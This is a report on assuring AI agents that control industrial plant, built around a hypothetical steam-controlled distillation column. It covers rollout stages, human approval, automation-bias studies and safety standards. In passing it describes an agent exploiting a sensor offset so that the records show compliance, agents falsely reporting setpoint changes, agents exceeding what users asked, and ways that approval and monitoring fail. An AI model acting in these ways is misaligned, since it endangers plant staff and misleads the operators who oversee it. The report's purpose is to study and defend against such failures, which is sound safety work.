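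The agent also learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F and got 45 °F in the pipe. This was harmless if the pipe's thermometer was right. If it had read too low, the agent would have learned to push the real temperature over the limit while every record showed compliance.

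The accounts of Google's data centres, Fadhili, Ruwais and Intel include no reports of injuries or damaged equipment. The agents may have caused no accidents, which is plausible given their limits and the short time many have run. It is also possible that a protection stopped an accident that an agent had begun to cause, and the plant recorded an ordinary trip. If an agent raised the steam and the interlock then shut it off, the maintenance log might show only high pressure, and an investigator without a record of the agent's commands could blame the condenser.

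Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. A supplier may lose sales by disclosing one, and an operator may not want to publicise a near miss at a hazardous site. Unless reporting is mandatory, the number of incidents that become public depends on who chooses to disclose them.

Suppose 20 agents each run for a year and nobody publishes a dangerous event. If every event became public, the operator could use the rule of three to be 95% confident that the average rate was no more than 0.15 a year for each agent. If only one event in ten became public, the limit would be 1.5 a year. Without knowing both the number of agents and the share of events that companies disclose, the operator can't calculate a limit.

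A supplier could make its record informative by giving each customer the total operating hours and a list of every trip, hand-back and broken limit at its other sites, with the corresponding figures for the old controls. A contract could require this even where the law does not. Because the supplier would compile the list itself, a new customer should also speak to the operators of some of those plants, including one that stopped using the agent.

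### A staged rollout for the column

Google moved from advice to direct control, starting with narrow limits. Aramco expanded one subsection at a time, and JSR ran a 35-day trial before its longer one. Ford also argues that agents should gain authority in steps, with evidence from each step supporting the next. These accounts leave out what result would have stopped the expansion. The operator should decide that before the first stage, because after a year of savings it will be tempting to excuse a bad event.

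The stages below use invented figures for the column.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for advancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Record proposals | Engineers can explain every proposal that the gate would have refused |
| 2. Advice | Recommend a steam setpoint | Engineers have reviewed its advice on hot afternoons and during feed changes |
| 3. Approval | Send a change after a person accepts it | In 1,000 changes in a row, the agent's report matches the gate's log |
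| 4. Narrow limits | Choose 8.5 to 10 tonnes an hour on alternate days | One year with no dangerous pressure rise to which the agent contributed, and crossings of 1.8 bar within the agreed margin |
| 5. Full limits | Choose 8 to 11 tonnes an hour, or less if the condenser cannot cope | Continuous control requires a separate decision |

The condition for leaving stage 3 is based on the false reports in Korea. A thousand matching reports would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the agent's reports are false, as long as conditions stay similar. That is not good enough for staff to rely on the agent's account in an emergency, so the gate's log remains the official record at every later stage.

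The upper limit of 10 tonnes in stage 4 is below the 10.5 tonnes that the condenser can handle even when the cooling water is at 28 °C. A bad choice by the agent would waste steam or spoil the product, but could not overload a condenser that is working properly. The agent could still do harm if the cooling failed, so the ordinary control system still makes the emergency cut. If the column needs more than 10 tonnes, the present controls take over.

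Alternating days for a year gives each side about six months and, at 200 crossings of 1.8 bar a year, about 100 crossings. That is enough to test a 50% margin, but testing a 20% margin would take nearly four years. No practical stage can show directly that the agent meets its budget of 0.012 dangerous rises a year. The move to stage 5 therefore also depends on the gate, the separate safety system and the engineers' reasons for believing that near misses still lead to accidents at the same rate.

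The operator should end the trial and reconsider the whole claim if the agent causes even one dangerous rise, although many months without one cannot prove safety. An agent that just met its budget would have only a 0.6% chance of causing a dangerous rise during its six months of control in stage 4, so the operator should not wait for a second. The operator should also end the trial and reconsider the claim if a command reaches the plant without passing through the gate.

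Less serious problems should reduce the agent's authority. For example, if it falsely reports a setpoint change, it could go back to only giving advice until engineers find the cause. It should also lose authority if it requests a command that would have overpressured the column, even if the gate refused it. Otherwise, a good gate would hide evidence that the agent was becoming more dangerous.

The return to conventional control needs to be automatic when waiting for a person would take too long. At the column, the triggers could be:

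- pressure above 1.8 bar
- a missing or implausible reading
- no valid command by the deadline
- five refused commands in a row, the rule that ended one of the Korean runs
- a difference between the setpoint that the gate sent and the one it read back

In a routine return, the old controls should start from the current setpoint and move gradually, as at Google. If the pressure is already above 1.8 bar, a gradual change would keep too much steam flowing, so the control system has to cut the flow straight to 8 tonnes an hour. Engineers should practise both kinds of return during the trial, at times the agent cannot predict, because a backup that nobody has used for a year may no longer work.

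A person should decide when the agent resumes. In the building trials, Trane had to turn a switch by hand to restart the agent after anyone manually disabled it. This gives engineers a chance to look for the cause.

Every new version of the agent should go back to the simulator and then to shadow running. The operator could also add a quicker check used by Luo and colleagues, who wrote down a few dozen relationships that any sound model of the plant should reproduce, such as the effect of running one chiller instead of two. They used the combined score as the main test of whether to deploy each new version. For the column, one such relationship is that more steam raises the pressure, and does so faster when the cooling water is warm. A version that gets this wrong should not be deployed, no matter how much steam it saved in the simulator.

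## Human approval, and what operators and their staff report

Early in the column's rollout, someone in the control room must accept each change in the steam before it takes effect. This approval is a protection layer, like the interlock or the relief valve. Its probability of failure on demand is the share of dangerous proposals that staff accept or stop too late. An operator can measure that share in about a year, whereas measuring the agent's own rate of dangerous decisions could take centuries.

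### How reliable approval has to be

The hypothetical agent described earlier makes one dangerous decision in every 100,000, or about 0.35 a year, and the column's budget allows 0.012. If human approval were the only safeguard, staff would have to stop about 97% of dangerous proposals to stay within that budget. If they missed one in ten, 0.035 a year would get through, almost three times the budget.

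To stop a dangerous proposal, a person has to notice it, understand the state of the plant, judge the action and intervene in time. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, staff would stop 96% of dangerous proposals, which is slightly too few. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, adds that the error has to be detectable, which staff cannot ensure by trying harder. If the column's only pressure sensor reads too low, the agent and the person checking it may both see a safe pressure when the real pressure is dangerous.

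Approval also can't prevent harm that results from the agent failing to propose an action. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, if the cooling weakens and the agent leaves the steam unchanged, staff have no proposal to review.

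### Time available and time needed

Staff can take as long as they like to consider a proposal to increase the steam, because leaving the steam unchanged normally does no harm. But if cooling fails and the pressure rises at 0.05 bar a minute, it goes from 1.8 bar to the trip in four minutes. Cutting the steam takes three minutes to stop the rise, so staff have one minute to approve the cut.

Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to notice the request, 90 seconds to check the pressure and the cooling water, 60 seconds to decide and 30 seconds to accept. In this invented example, approval takes 3.5 minutes.

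| Pressure when the agent asks for the cut | Minutes until the trip | Minutes left for approval | Result if staff need 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bar | 10 | 7 | In time |
| 1.6 bar | 8 | 5 | In time |
| 1.7 bar | 6 | 3 | Half a minute late |
| 1.8 bar | 4 | 1 | Two and a half minutes late |

If a flood of alarms doubled staff response time to seven minutes, the agent would have to request emergency cuts at 1.5 bar. That is the column's average pressure under the present controls, so the agent would be making these requests during normal operation.

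An operator should base this calculation on slow responses rather than average ones. If half of all approvals take longer than 3.5 minutes, a design that allows 3.5 minutes fails half the time. The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. A request for more steam should expire. For an emergency cut, the safer default is to act without approval, as the column's ordinary control system already does above 1.8 bar.

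### When the advice is wrong

Even with enough time, people often accept bad advice from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A strict way to measure it, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to count only cases in which someone judged correctly and then switched to a wrong recommendation.

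An experiment on physicians resembles the problem of overseeing an agent that slowly gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

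Requiring half the physicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's did not protect them, though it should have. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unassisted answers were about as accurate as before, so they were abandoning correct judgements. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

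Other experiments found similar problems with different tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose between two manoeuvres with advice from an automated aid. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied approval itself by having 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for.

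| Experiment | Task | What happened when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classify heart sounds | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the AI got worse |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Rate mammograms | Correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | Choose a manoeuvre | Participants followed 57% of wrong recommendations, compared with 75% of right ones |
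| Yan | Approve an agent's actions one by one | Participants let through about 40% of the excessive actions |

None of these groups came near the 97% that the column would need, but the errors were still far more common than a plant would tolerate. None of the participants worked in a control room. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias of only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, so the rate evidently depends on the task and on what researchers count.

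Experts doing their own jobs may also be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In all four, experts worked on tasks that suited their expertise. Three of the other nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and they found much weaker effects. This is a fair reason to expect experienced control-room staff to do better, but the radiologists were experts too, and more than half of the most experienced group's ratings were wrong when the AI was wrong.

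A visible sign of trouble seems to help people most in spotting an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote computer programs. They readily found the problem when a faulty program failed its checks, but when it passed they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. At the column, staff would probably reject a request for 12 tonnes of steam an hour, but the gate already blocks that. The dangerous proposals that reach them will mostly look normal, such as 10.5 tonnes on an afternoon when the condenser can handle only 10.

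Better displays have so far had modest effects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, showing people how the aid worked did not significantly change how often they followed its mistakes. Making rejection easy may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An operator that requires one click to accept a steam proposal but a written reason to reject it makes a dangerous proposal easier to accept than to reject.

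### Experiments in simulated control rooms

The experiment most like a working plant used a simulator of formaldehyde production. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, and analysed data from 87. Each participant faced three faults in which automatic equipment failed and they had to take over. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating until a colleague on site could repair the fault.

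One group had only basic equipment. The second also had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI that diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to recover. In the two easier faults, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the AI did not significantly improve outcomes or reduce errors. But each group had only about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

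Filtering the alarms, a much simpler change, did reduce errors significantly in the flood. The researchers tested about a dozen measures for each fault, so this result could be due to chance, but it fits the experience of refineries where staff have more alarms than they can read. An operator planning to rely on human approval should probably fix the alarms first.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports on 47 participants in what appear to be the last two groups of the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence. The AI recommended exact settings, which participants entered themselves. Those with the AI were faster but scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The paper treats the AI's recommendations as ideal, so the experiment shows how people use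 good advice under pressure, but not whether they would have caught a bad recommendation, which is what approval is for.

### How approval becomes routine, and how skills fade

If the column's agent makes a proposal every 15 minutes and five teams share the shifts, each team sees about 7,000 proposals a year. About seven of those are bad, and each team sees a dangerous one once in 14 years. Someone who accepted every proposal without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and would have almost no chance to learn that the proposals needed checking.

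One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they had checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to do a good job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which software agents mishandled files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request did not explain what the action would do. Because the reports cover only incidents, they can't show how often approval works.

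Asking for approval less often may not be enough. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about. They received 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for participants who had to approve everything, but they let through more of the excessive actions, about 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. The conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why this group let more through.

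A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that the agent deserves more authority. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If staff accept 1,000 steam proposals in a row, the operator needs to know how long they looked at each one before counting the approvals in the agent's favour.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. Suppose staff now adjust the steam five times in each eight-hour shift, so each of the five teams makes about 1,100 changes a year. If the agent takes over and hands the column back ten times a year, each team gets two chances to practise, probably both in difficult conditions. The evidence that skills fade in this way is limited. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees felt their programming had become rusty, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people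 may lose skills, but their experiment did not test this. Neither study measured the skills of control-room staff. An operator could do so by timing how staff respond to the same simulated cooling failure every few months. Having staff run the column with the present controls on alternate days would preserve some practice.

### What companies say they need

TechTarget cites a 2026 qualitative study in which industrial companies named verification, qualification standards and outputs that vary from run to run as barriers to adoption. It does not name the study, but the description matches the 16 interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues. Those interviews were about software development, so they provide little direct evidence on whether the same companies would let an agent control a plant.

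The researchers chose people who could see how their company used AI, and interviewed each for more than 45 minutes on average. They recruited through professional networks, which favoured people already interested in AI. Seven of the 12 companies had over 1,000 employees, and in four of those a single person described the whole company's practice. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the practices. The companies of the Software Center, an industry partner, partly funded the work.

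Four barriers recurred:

- agents could not use all the relevant information, which was often scattered across departments
- they performed poorly on a company's own languages, tools and definitions
- their outputs varied, and no test could establish that the result was what the company intended
- confidentiality kept data on the premises, which often meant using weaker models

The third barrier matters most for authority. One safety-regulated company used agents to assess the risk of malfunctions only as an experiment, because safety work required documented limits on the system's behaviour. A participant explained that people need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses to use it in such work. Human review remained the accepted check and had become a bottleneck. One company required two reviewers for code, and two participants said that writing code themselves was faster than checking the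 agent's when tasks were complex or unusual. Control-room staff might find the same with a steam proposal, since judging whether 9.3 tonnes is right takes much the same knowledge as choosing that amount.

Agent systems outside these companies also commonly depend on people to check their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields. In that study, 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Such tools are only beginning to appear in power-grid control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one of the first, GridOptions, which offers staff several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the decision to them.

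Accounts of the evidence that engineers want are mostly general. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists the amount, quality and diversity of the data that went into a model, and a clear comparison with existing methods. It adds that aviation regulators require an auditable chain of evidence. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, recommends keeping reviewers' workloads manageable and showing them the evidence behind an agent's warnings. The advice is sensible, though the trade magazine tags the article with the name of Cority, a supplier in the field. A software company led the SAILS interviews, which were about supply chains.

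None of these sources gives a figure that an operator would accept, such as a maximum rate of dangerous decisions, a trial length or a non-inferiority margin. A more useful survey would need funding from someone who doesn't sell agents. It would describe the steam agent to plant managers and ask what result would persuade them to let it write setpoints, and what result would make them withdraw that permission.

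Even a good survey would measure trust, which can be very different from safety. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the physicians' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. A supplier's report that 90% of control-room staff trust its agent may help predict whether they will use it. That trust could even make human approval a weaker safeguard, because staff who trust the agent have less reason to check it.

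### Measuring whether approval helps

The case for requiring approval of consequential actions is that people know things the agent doesn't, such as that a maintenance crew is working beside the column. They can also question the goal, not just the action, and a few minutes' delay is minor compared with irreversible damage. The physicians did correct some of the AI's mistakes. Once its accuracy dropped, they did better than the AI, but worse than they would have done without it.

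The case against approval is that it adds little when people lack the time or information to judge, and that it can make a weak arrangement look strong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more authority than its settings suggest. An agent rated on the column's scale as acting after approval would then, in practice, be writing setpoints by itself. People can also make a good system's results worse. When the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians who used it were only 81% accurate.

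Which position is right depends on the task, and an operator can test this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. If staff caught 88 inserted dangerous proposals in a row, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 3.4% of such proposals, as the column's budget requires. Spread over a year, the 88 insertions would be one in every 400 proposals.

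Staff would probably be more alert during the test than in normal operation, because they would see dangerous proposals about 250 times as often. This is a weakness of the test, so the operator should keep inserting dangerous proposals for as long as the plant relies on approval. The inserted proposals should resemble the agent's likely mistakes, and some should depend on a false sensor reading. They should arrive at night and during alarm floods as well as on quiet mornings.

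| Measurement | Supports approval | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the slowest 5% of reviews | Shorter than the time available | Longer than the time available |
| Inserted dangerous proposals that staff accept | No more than the budget allows | More than the budget allows |
| Good proposals that staff reject | Few, or rejection does no harm | Many, including needed cuts in steam |
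| Time to regain competent control after a handover | Stays the same over the months | Grows as staff lose practice |
| Results in the simulator for the agent alone, staff alone and both together | Both together do best | Both together do worse than either alone |

Average accuracy is not a good substitute for these measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

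At the column, whether to require approval may well depend on the action. Staff have time to consider an increase in steam, so requiring their approval is worthwhile if they catch enough of the mistakes inserted to test them. For an emergency cut at 1.8 bar, they have one minute. Unless drills show that even the slowest of them can decide in that time, requiring approval only delays the cut.

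## Standards, official guidance and the assurance case

An operator that has collected proofs, simulations, operating records and tests of human approval has to decide whether this evidence is enough, and may have to convince a regulator that it is. Laws bind the operator, standards describe accepted engineering practice, and official guidance is advice the operator does not have to follow. None of them yet states how much evidence would justify letting an AI agent set the steam supply to a distillation column.

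### What the law requires

Most of the binding rules apply to the plant, whatever controls it. Britain's rules on major accident hazards, the EU's Seveso III Directive and the US rule on process safety management require companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to control the risk of a major accident. An agent that can overpressure a column adds to that risk, so these rules cover it even though they don't mention AI.

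The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include safety components used in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on that list, so the duties probably would not apply to the column's agent, though they might apply to a similar agent at a waterworks.

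Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. In July 2026, an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

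From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This would cover a learning system inside a machine's emergency stop, but probably not an agent that only adjusts the steam supply.

Only a harmonised standard, which the EU lists officially, gives a manufacturer a legal presumption that its product complies with these laws. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions, did not have this status, although a manufacturer could still use it to support a declaration of conformity.

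### What the functional-safety standards demand

IEC 61508 covers all industries, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems working correctly. Engineers identify a hazard, define a function that prevents it, and choose a SIL for that function. At the column, the function might be to shut off the steam within ten seconds when pressure reaches 2.0 bar. The standards set requirements for the function's whole life, from design and installation through regular testing to any later modification.

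Engineers can calculate the effect of random hardware faults, but to prevent design errors in software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. Under these methods, engineers write down what the program must do, then check that the code does it. A trained model does not fit this process, because nobody fully specifies its behaviour before training.

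*AI at work* (2021) found that IEC 61508 did not consider the particular features of AI systems. However, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points to a table in the standard that marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer may still use the technique after justifying it to an assessor. Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry concerns software that rearranges a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, and that it does not settle whether AI may be used for normal control.

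One proposal is to treat the AI's errors like random hardware failures and count both toward the same limit. Suppose a SIL 1 function may have at most 10 dangerous failures in a million hours, and its hardware accounts for 4. That leaves 6 for the AI, or about one dangerous error every 19 years. The assessor would need access to the model to check that it meets this limit. The alternative is to rely on its operating record, but Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 1 at 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of operation on one column.

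The proposal is sensible for a model whose errors engineers can describe statistically. Its worked example sorts objects into two groups using a single measurement, assumed to follow a known distribution. But nobody has a comparable description of the errors a language model might make while reading alarms and maintenance notes.

It is also unclear whether the standard covers an agent that only gives advice. Braband and Schäbe say that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. But *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists decision-support tools among the systems that IEC 61508 can apply to, if wrong results may affect safety. The second view is safer for the column, because staff who can override bad advice often fail to do so.

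### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classes AI

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It gives information, not requirements, so nobody can certify an agent against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text, which classifies AI first by how close it is to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the column |
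|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | AI decides when the interlock shuts off the steam |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | AI checks the interlock's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | AI writes the interlock's logic |
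| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function makes no automatic decisions | AI helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent changes how often the interlock has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI writes the monthly energy report |

The other classification sorts AI technology by how far existing methods can assure it. Engineers can develop and review a class I system using existing safety standards alone. A class II system needs additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that are sufficient. No known set of methods is sufficient for a class III system.

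Existing standards are enough for any class I system and for any system at level D. At all other levels, class II systems need extra requirements, and TR 5469 offers no adequate method for class III systems. An operator therefore has to determine whether the column's agent is at level C or D, and whether it belongs to class II or III.

One product can contain parts from different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network whose underlying software libraries belong to class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III. So even if a supplier's agent runs on certified software, the certificate is not evidence that the agent chooses sensible steam flows. A small network trained by reinforcement learning might reach class II, since engineers can analyse and test it over a limited range of inputs. A large language model would be much harder to place in that class.

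### How often the agent calls on the safety system

Keeping the agent off the interlock's network is not enough to put it at level D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act, and the column's agent can do this just by adjusting the steam.

Suppose dangerous pressure rises increase from 0.088 to 0.5 a year after an operator connects the agent. An inspector who tested only the interlock would find nothing wrong, because it still fails once in 100 demands, as its certificate states, and the agent has never sent it a signal. But the interlock now fails to stop 0.005 rises a year instead of 0.00088, so the relief valve has to act about 5.7 times as often.

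Level C is a better classification than level D even if the operator narrowly limits what the agent may do, because the agent still affects the interlock. The fourth stage of the column's rollout, for example, caps the steam at 10 tonnes an hour. If the cooling fails when the steam is at that cap instead of the usual 9 tonnes, the pressure reaches the trip point sooner and the ordinary controls have less time to prevent a trip.

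Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, show how difficult this boundary is to draw. Their AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread in a confined space on a ship during refueling, so that staff can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If it does reach that concentration, a separate, conventional system shuts everything down.

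Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D because the shutdown system works without it. That separation would prevent a fault in the AI from disabling the shutdown system. But the forecast is meant to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and TR 5469 uses a reduced demand rate as an example of level C. A wrong forecast could also reassure staff when they ought to act. The AI and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors, so one bad reading could cause errors in both.

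TR 5469's scheme allows an AI at levels A to C to learn only during development, while an AI at level D may continue learning in use. An agent that an engineer retrains every day on the column's latest data would therefore be hard to fit into level C.

TR 5469 describes three ways to make up for an unreliable AI:

- a simpler backup takes over, like the column's trusted controller
- a supervisor restricts the AI to safe actions, like the action gate
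- several AI systems produce answers, and other software compares or combines them

Egawa and Mariani present the third approach, a vote between AI systems, mainly as a last resort for cases in which engineers have neither a backup nor known limits. The systems should differ in their training data, designers, sensors and methods, since otherwise they may all make the same mistake. The column has a backup and known limits, so an operator has little reason to rely on a vote between three agents.

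### The standard still to come

ISO and IEC are turning the technical report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Engineers are meant to use this part with existing functional-safety standards, such as IEC 61511. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says the second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. It adds that the series applies to all kinds of AI and discusses how security threats can affect safety.

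TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and found no existing standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems. A supplier that claims in 2026 to comply with TS 22440 can only have followed a draft.

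IEC is also revising IEC 61508, and says that the third edition, which will replace the one from 2010, clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The second part of the new edition reached the final-text stage on 29 May 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. A draft scope published by BSI includes class I software, and class II software if the developer also meets TS 22440, but does not mention class III. Once the new edition and TS 22440 are in force, the maker of a small trained model may have a recognised way to use it in a safety function, though the maker of a language model probably will not.

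### Official advice on AI in plants

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 deals with AI in operational technology, which means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and how suppliers develop it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular plant and task.
3. Establish governance and methods of assurance.
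4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, an operator should ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For the column, this means comparing the agent with a better-tuned conventional controller, which might save much of the steam the agent would and would be far easier to assure.

CISA advises operators to test AI away from the live plant first and to define the results that would trigger a return to conventional control. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as readings from a separate sensor. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network. An agent that only gives advice could work this way, but one that changes setpoints needs some way to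 send commands into that network, which makes a secure gate more important.

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. This clearly rules out a language model that decides when to trip the column. It is less clear whether the guidance rules out one that chooses the steam setpoint, because that choice is not a safety function, even though it affects how often the interlock has to act. CISA separately advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. This advice would discourage giving any kind of agent the third or fourth level of authority.

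This advice is cautious, but it gives operators few numbers. A fictional example about generator maintenance sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, yet its safety requirement is only that false alarms be "rare". The guidance is also voluntary. It acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure needs.

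The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), set out its approach to AI in a 2024 white paper and produced a joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators on AI in nuclear applications. It also commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the consultancy Adelard, which informs ONR's work but is not its formal position. Adelard finds AI difficult to assure because it often has no specification of its expected behaviour, its decisions are opaque, and testing has limits. It therefore recommends analysing the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI, before analysing the AI itself.

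Adelard is especially doubtful about systems that keep learning while they operate. To assure one, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. In its report, Adelard instead assumes that AI for nuclear sites finishes its training before deployment. A chemical company does not have to follow advice written for nuclear sites, but the reasoning applies equally well to the column.

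### An assurance case for the column

Without a standard that sets a pass mark, the operator has to make its own argument. An assurance case starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence. For the column, the top claim could be:

*Version 3 of the agent, acting through version 2 of the gate, will cause no more than 0.012 dangerous pressure rises a year while the column is within its operating envelope.*

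The operating envelope has to be specific enough for software to check. In this example, the agent may act when all these conditions hold:

- the feed is within 10% of its normal rate
- the cooling water is between 10 and 28 °C
- pressure is below 1.8 bar, and the reading agrees with the temperature of the boiling liquid
- the interlock, relief valve and ordinary controls are in service
- the column is not starting up or shutting down

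The table below divides the top claim into seven sub-claims and lists a doubt that could defeat each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the ways the agent could overpressure the column | Hazard studies, interviews with staff | The column behaves in a way that only the night shift knows about |
| The agent issues no more than 0.12 dangerous commands a year | Simulator tests, live trial, near misses | The simulator has too few hot afternoons or gets the condenser wrong |
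| The gate stops at least nine in ten of those commands | Exhaustive check of its rules, fault tests | Some dangerous commands are within the gate's limits |
| Every command passes through the gate | Attempts to write from all other accounts | Somebody adds a new account later |
| The ordinary controls cut the steam in time | Regular drills at different pressures | The steam valve sticks or the pressure sensor reads low |
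| The interlock and relief valve remain as reliable as before | Test and maintenance records | The agent wears out a valve that the interlock also uses |
| Control returns safely when conditions leave the envelope | Unannounced handovers | Staff have lost practice |

The case also rests on assumptions, such as that the protections fail independently and that the supplier has described every part of the agent that can change. The operator should list these separately because nobody has proved them. Each needs an owner and a way to find out if it stops being true.

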